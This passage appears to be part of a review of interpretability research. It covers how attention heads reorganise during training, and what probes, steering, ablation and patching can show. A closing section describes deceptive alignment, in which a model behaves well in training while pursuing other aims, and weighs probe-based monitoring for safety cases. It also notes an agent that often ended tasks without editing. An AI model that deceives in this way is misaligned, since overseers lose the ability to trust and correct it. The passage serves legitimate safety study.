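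A model with only one task can still reorganise after solving it. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer without MLP blocks to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. At each step, a head attends most to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one, and its OV circuit copies that number to the output.

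In preliminary experiments, a version with one head reached 100 per cent accuracy at around step 100. Its structure changed again near step 1,000, when a regular striped pattern appeared in the OV circuit while accuracy stayed the same. The model's local learning coefficient also fell, which indicates a simpler solution. This coefficient estimates how broad the region of low loss is around the current weights, and a broader region gives a lower value.

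The two-head version changed more clearly. After the first hundred steps, its loss was roughly flat and both heads were copying numbers from partly overlapping ranges. The heads later divided the numbers between them, each copying only certain ranges, and the local learning coefficient fell. Urdshals and Urdshals interpret this as a natural preference for simpler solutions. The heads still divided the numbers without weight decay, though less cleanly, so weight decay cannot be the whole explanation.

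However, the loss on lists like those in training also fell while the heads were dividing the numbers. The model's probabilities were still improving, so gradient descent could have changed the heads simply because doing so lowered the loss. The experiment therefore doesn't separate a preference for simplicity from an improvement that accuracy doesn't measure. In Pythia, by contrast, the median agreement gap hardly changed between step 2,000 and the end of training, so better performance on agreement itself is a less likely reason for the new heads.

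The final arrangement also depended on the training data. When Urdshals and Urdshals used lists with an average gap of 2.2 between neighbouring numbers instead of 4.7, the heads first divided the numbers between them, but one head's share kept shrinking. Eventually that head began to lower the scores of the numbers it attended to, while the other copied the whole range. Removing the suppressing head from the trained model left accuracy unchanged and only slightly increased the loss.

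As the first head's share shrank, the model's loss increased on lists with wider gaps. A test that used only lists like those in training would not have shown this increase.

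## What a snapshot of a model's internals can and cannot show

A model can keep a skill while the heads behind it change, so a snapshot of one checkpoint cannot show that a circuit will last. The snapshot can also mislead researchers about what the model can do at that checkpoint. Three studies from 2026 found internal signals in models whose answers were still poor. All three used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors to recover information such as the correct answer to a question.

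### A perfect probe in a model that could not count

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to count characters. Each input named three target characters, followed by 256 shuffled characters from Shakespeare, of which between one and ten were targets. One model gave the total directly, while the other first listed the targets in the order they occurred. If the targets in the text were T, b, n and b, for example, the second model had to write those four characters and then "4". Both models had four layers of eight heads. After 10,000 training steps, the listing model had 95 per cent accuracy and the direct one had 21 per cent.

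At step 400, the listing model gave the right total 12 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, and only 2 per cent of its lists were correct. Shan and colleagues then gave the model the correct list and took its internal vector at the point where it should state the total. A probe read the total from that vector with 100 per cent accuracy.

The supplied list explains most of this difference. Each listed character adds two tokens, so the total can be worked out from the list's length, and a probe might recover it even if the model had found no targets in the text. Shan and colleagues conclude only that the total can be read from a correct list before the model can reliably write one.

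An attention score gave a better idea of the model's ability. It measured how much each head attended to the next target in the text when the model was about to list that target. The highest score at step 400 was 0.006. A head that attended equally to all of the roughly 270 preceding tokens would score about 0.004, so no head had yet learned to find the targets.

Another probe, which read how many targets the model had listed so far, became less accurate as the model improved. Its accuracy fell from 73.7 per cent at step 200 to 31.4 per cent at the end of training. Shan and colleagues suggest that its high early accuracy may reflect the regular structure of the lists.

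They fitted their probes on 200 inputs and tested them on 100 others, so the probes could not have memorised the test items. But they trained only one model of each kind and ran the probes at 11 checkpoints, always on the layer that worked best in the finished model.

### Readable information that did not steer the output

In the counting study, the probe was given a correct list, while the model had to write its own. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compares probes and behaviour without this advantage in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. The prompts came from four families of short tasks, one of which set the correct answer against an answer the model had learned to expect.

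Xun's behavioural measure is the lead of the designated answer's logit over the highest other logit:

$$s(x) = z_{t^*}(x) - \max_{t \neq t^*} z_t(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $t^*$ the designated answer token and $z_t$ the logit of token $t$. Xun evaluated both this measure and the probe by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

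The probes scored at least 0.99 on the development data in every model from step 1,000 on. The models' own outputs took much longer to separate the items, based on their behavioural scores.

| Model | Step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.647 | 0.527 | 0.607 | 0.711 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.534 | 0.621 | 0.791 | 0.968 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.569 | 0.570 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
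| Pythia 12B | 0.524 | 0.561 | 0.752 | 0.909 |

Xun also tested whether the probe's direction could steer the output. Xun added a vector of length 1 in that direction to the model's internal vector and compared the change in $s$ with the effect of random vectors of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe's direction did no better or worse than random ones. Four of the other five effects were negative, and all four occurred within the first 2,000 steps. The only positive effect, in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of the 48 comparisons would cross Xun's threshold by chance, and Xun accepts that the positive result may be noise.

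Xun concludes that models form readable representations well before their outputs use them. One strength of the study is that Xun fixed the measures and decision rules before collecting the data, and reported that the results for both main hypotheses, about when steering starts to work, were indeterminate. A repeat on two OLMo-2 models showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

A near-perfect probe score at the first checkpoint may mean only that the prompt itself reveals the target, since even an untrained transformer passes on information about its input. Running the same probe on an untrained model would have tested this, but Xun reports no such control.

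### Did the model ignore the information, or was the edit too weak?

Steering may have failed because later layers did not use the information, or because the edit was too small or pointed in the wrong direction. Xun argues that the edit was not too small, since the effect stayed flat at every strength tested. This argument holds only if some of those strengths were large enough to change the output, and Xun does not state the range.

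The largest average effect was 0.016 logits, which changes the odds between the designated answer and its closest rival by only 1.6 per cent. Xun treats an effect as unresolved if it is smaller than the typical effect of a random edit, which was about 0.029 logits in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 in the largest one. In these models, the experiment therefore could not distinguish a small effect from none.

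The direction may also have been wrong. A probe finds a direction that separates the items well, but later layers may read the same information along a different one. Xun reports that the internal vectors' component along the probe's direction grew up to 57-fold during training, and takes this as evidence that models represent the target more and more strongly while using it less. However, this component would also grow if the vectors became longer overall.

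Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used much stronger edits on Pythia models. Their prompts listed pairs such as "lock: balance", followed by distracting tokens and a question about one of the pairs. When a model answered wrongly, they pushed its internal vector away from the answer it had given and towards another. Each push was half as long as the vector. They aimed it at the correct answer, at the answer a probe had read from the model, or in a random direction. The table shows how many wrong answers each push corrected in Pythia 1.4B.

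| Step | Wrong answers | Push towards correct answer | Push towards probe's answer | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 8,000, steering towards the correct answer already corrected 80 per cent of the errors. The tasks and layers differ from Xun's, so this does not refute the results in *Lagged Coupling*, but it shows that steering can strongly affect a Pythia model early in training. The small effects Xun found are therefore weak evidence that Pythia models generally fail to use information that a probe can read.

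The probe's errors were a large part of the problem at step 8,000. The two pushes are identical whenever the probe is right, so it must have been wrong in at least 183 of the 298 cases, the difference between 239 and 56. Pushing towards the probe's answers also lowered accuracy over all prompts at that step, from 25.5 to 23.8 per cent, but the same push at the end of training raised it from 32.3 to 75.3 per cent.

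In Pythia 6.9B, the share of errors corrected by steering towards the right answer rose more gradually, from 13 per cent at step 1,000 to 46 per cent at step 8,000 and 87 per cent at the end of training. This fits Xun's view that steering becomes effective later than probing. However, Ravulapalli and Chadha chose a different layer at each checkpoint, which may explain some of the increase.

### An internal signal at chance accuracy

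*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) studies a 30-million-parameter transformer that applies the same block of four layers repeatedly to each question. The questions are about an invented world of entities and relations. To answer a two-hop question, the model must follow two relations from a starting entity. There are 40 possible answers, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.025.

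At one point in training, a measure of how the model's internal state responds to the content of a question reached 93.25. A control for the effect of parsing the sentence reached 88.5. Lam-Muir had set 89.5 in advance as the boundary for ruling out parsing as the explanation. Accuracy on new two-hop questions was 0.025, the same as guessing.

Fixing the boundary beforehand prevents a researcher from choosing one that the result will pass. But the margin is modest, and the result comes from a single point in training. A model could also respond to a question's content without being close to answering it correctly. Lam-Muir presents the result as a local observation and does not use it to determine when the model learned anything.

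Lam-Muir also trained probes to read the answer itself, using only questions that the model had not yet answered correctly. For questions in English-like sentences, the probe was right 5.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for an untrained model and 4.8 per cent for a baseline based on answer frequency. For questions written in symbols, it was right 10.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent for both the untrained model and the baseline. The second result is more convincing because the first barely exceeds the baseline. Even so, a probe that is wrong about nine times in ten does not show that the model has worked out the answer. Lam-Muir did not intervene on the internal states, so neither result shows that the model used the information.

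Lam-Muir had planned to plot the probe's accuracy through training but found that the curve would be uninterpretable, because the test uses only questions the model gets wrong. Suppose a probe is right on 20 per cent of 50 easy questions and 5 per cent of 50 hard ones, for an average of 12.5 per cent. Once the model answers the easy questions correctly, they drop out of the test, and the average falls to 5 per cent even though the model represents the hard ones as it did before. Using a fixed set of questions would avoid this, but no set that covered every answer at least twice stayed eligible across even two neighbouring checkpoints. The same problem affects any comparison of probe accuracy on a model's errors at different checkpoints, because the model makes different errors at each.

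### What each method supports

An attention score shows where a head attends. A very low score can show that the head is not doing a particular search, but a high score does not show how much the model depends on it. When Shan and colleagues removed the eight heads that attended most strongly to the next target in the finished counting model, the model listed the next character correctly 68.2 per cent of the time, compared with 77.3 per cent when they removed other heads from the same layers. They also found an important head that a search for target-finding heads would have missed. It attends from each listed character to the separator just before it, and removing its output there lowered accuracy on the total from 95 to 45 per cent.

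A probe shows that information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that the probe shared with the model changed the model's output much more often than removing features that only the probe relied on. Shan and colleagues found a similar result in two pretrained models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. A linear fit to the models' internal vectors accounted for 91 and 83 per cent of the variation in a running count, but shifting the vectors along the fitted direction did not reliably raise or lower the models' answers.

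If a probe fails to find information in a model, the information may still be there. The model in *Before the Choice* (2026) could choose competently between two actions, but a probe for an intermediate step towards the choice did worse than a baseline that used only the text and the model's observed choice. A follow-up showed that the probe's design made it insensitive to the labels' identity, so it might have missed information that was there.

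Ablation shows what the model depends on at a given checkpoint, but the result also depends on how researchers remove the component. When Shan and colleagues set the output of one first-layer head to zero in the direct counting model, the model stopped giving totals and repeated a marker on all 100 inputs. When they replaced the head's output with a fixed value instead, the model gave its original answer on every input. The model needed some output from the head, but that output apparently did not have to carry information about the text.

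Patching can show that changing an internal state changes the output under the conditions tested. In the listing model, Shan and colleagues copied one list item's state into the place of a neighbouring item's. If the state records progress through the list, the model should continue from the copied item. It did so in 45.0 per cent of cases, compared with 6.7 per cent without a change. But random changes of the same size produced the expected continuation in 29.0 per cent of cases, so the copied state in particular can account for only about 16 percentage points. The state also contained the character's identity, so the experiment doesn't isolate a count. Patching a finished model cannot show what limited learning earlier, so imposing attention patterns during training gave stronger evidence in the biography experiments.

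Researchers have to screen all heads at many checkpoints to find out whether a circuit persists. If they follow only the heads they found first, they can see those heads fade but not which heads replace them. Shan and colleagues scored all 32 heads every 100 steps. Even so, attention scores alone would miss changes in the OV circuits.

Such comparisons also assume that the checkpoint files are labeled correctly. Xun used another copy of the Pythia-2.8B checkpoints after finding that one public set contained identical weights under different step numbers, which would have made a circuit look perfectly stable across those steps.

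### Hidden progress or overstated competence?

Behavioural tests can miss important progress. When Lam-Muir trained the model on English-like questions, it took 13,055 epochs to master three-hop questions but only 8 more to master four-hop ones. During the first stage, it never answered more than 3 of 40 four-hop questions correctly, and it answered none correctly at the end of it. A test at that point would not have shown that the model was eight epochs from mastering them. Lam-Muir adds that this sequence does not show that the long first stage built something the model later reused.

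Probes can detect progress of this kind. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), probes recovered the correct output on all eight tasks, at every model size, from checkpoints where the models could not yet produce it. But a probe is trained on correct answers, so it may compute a step that the model has not learned. The paper treats the result as evidence that the information is present, not that the model can use it.

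A probe that succeeds where the model fails also doesn't prove that the answer was lost on its way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple example. Suppose the right answer is A or B, and the model always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model always chooses A, so it is wrong whenever B is right. A probe could correct all of these errors, but the output still contains the information needed to do so, because the right answer can always be read from B's score.

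Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for a loss of usable information between Pythia 1.4B's final internal vector and its output. They trained one classifier on the vector and another on the model's scores for the possible answers. On 193 items that the model answered wrongly at the end of training, the first classifier was right 14.0 per cent of the time and the second 18.1 per cent. They therefore found no sign of such a loss, although they had only 20 training examples per answer.

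Internal evidence for a hidden ability is stronger when the model's own computation produces the answer. In the modular addition experiments, removing interference from the model's output improved its accuracy, so the general algorithm was already working. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a comparable test on a model that predicts moves in a board game. Researchers changed the model's internal state so that a probe read a different board, and the predicted moves changed to fit that board. The probe identified what to change, but the model's remaining layers turned the change into moves. The counting study did not test its perfect probe this way at step 400, and the model could not write the list the probe relied on.

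### Measuring continuing change within a head

None of these methods directly measures whether a head is still being reorganised. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the local learning coefficient used in the sorting experiments so that it applies to a single head. (George Wang, the first author, is not the Wang of the biography dataset.) They hold the rest of the model fixed and ask how much the head's weights can vary before the loss rises:

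$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}$$

$V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby settings of the head's weights that keep the loss within $\epsilon$ of its current value. If the loss rises with the square of the distance in $d$ directions and stays flat in all others, halving $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^{d/2}$, and the coefficient is $d/2$. A head whose loss rises this way in six directions has a coefficient of 3, however many weights it has. A higher coefficient means that more about the head must be specified to keep the loss near its current value.

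In practice, they take noisy training steps that alter only the head's weights and measure how far the loss rises on average:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*)\right)$$

Here $w^*$ is the current setting, $\ell$ is the loss, $n$ is the sample size, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. Researchers can also calculate the coefficient on one kind of text, such as computer code.

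In a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks, the method produced curves for the 16 heads that began similarly and then diverged. A clustering algorithm that used only these curves grouped the heads by function. At the end of training, induction heads had low values, while heads that had memorised many common phrases had high ones. The number of memorised phrases accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in final values among those heads.

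The two induction heads ended with almost the same coefficient on general text, but one had a higher coefficient on code and developed several thousand steps later. Wang and colleagues confirmed the delay by ablating each head in turn and measuring when the other began to improve in-context learning.

Other heads changed roles between steps 8,500 and 50,000. One first-layer head first helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and later supported a second-layer head that closes brackets. Wang and colleagues disrupted only the connection between this bracket head and the first-layer heads that had memorised phrases. This increased the loss on nested brackets from about the point in training that the coefficients had suggested.

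The coefficient is an imperfect test of whether a head has settled. The theory behind it assumes that the model is at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training. Wang and colleagues cannot check the estimates against true values in a transformer, though they expect the ranking of heads to be correct. A change in the coefficient doesn't show what a head has started doing, so they needed ablation and patching to identify the new roles. A head can also change while its curve stays flat, because different functions can be equally complex, as the two induction heads show. The coefficient could also change because other parts of the model have changed.

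Different measures of the loss can lead to different conclusions about whether a whole model is still developing. In Wang and colleagues' model, the local learning coefficient mostly stopped rising after the induction heads had formed, but the total curvature of the loss kept increasing. The coefficient also doesn't always rise before accuracy does. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* found that the two rose at the same time in a model with 405,000 parameters.

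### Claims about safety assessment

In their survey, Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing different aims. Internal evidence could help, because a deceptive model's answers might look the same as an honest model's. They also say it is unclear whether current internal methods are good enough for this, and that researchers need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

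Xun claims that the results in *Lagged Coupling* support using probes to monitor models but not using probe directions to control them. On this view, a safety case that relies on probe accuracy alone cannot show that developers could steer the model.

That warning is sound, but the claim overstates the evidence both for monitoring and against steering. Xun describes the support for monitoring as unconditional, although the probes read answers in narrow, controlled tasks and may have picked up what the prompt already revealed. Detecting a dangerous intention in open-ended text would be much harder. The evidence against steering comes mainly from small edits, and Ravulapalli and Chadha obtained large effects with stronger ones.

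In one set of software-repair tasks, an agent based on gpt-oss-20B ended 28 per cent of its attempts without editing any file. This led Ravulapalli and Chadha to ask whether such a model could represent what it has to do and still not do it. Their experiments used short prompts instead of agent tasks, and they leave open whether the missing edits and the wrong answers to the prompts have the same cause.
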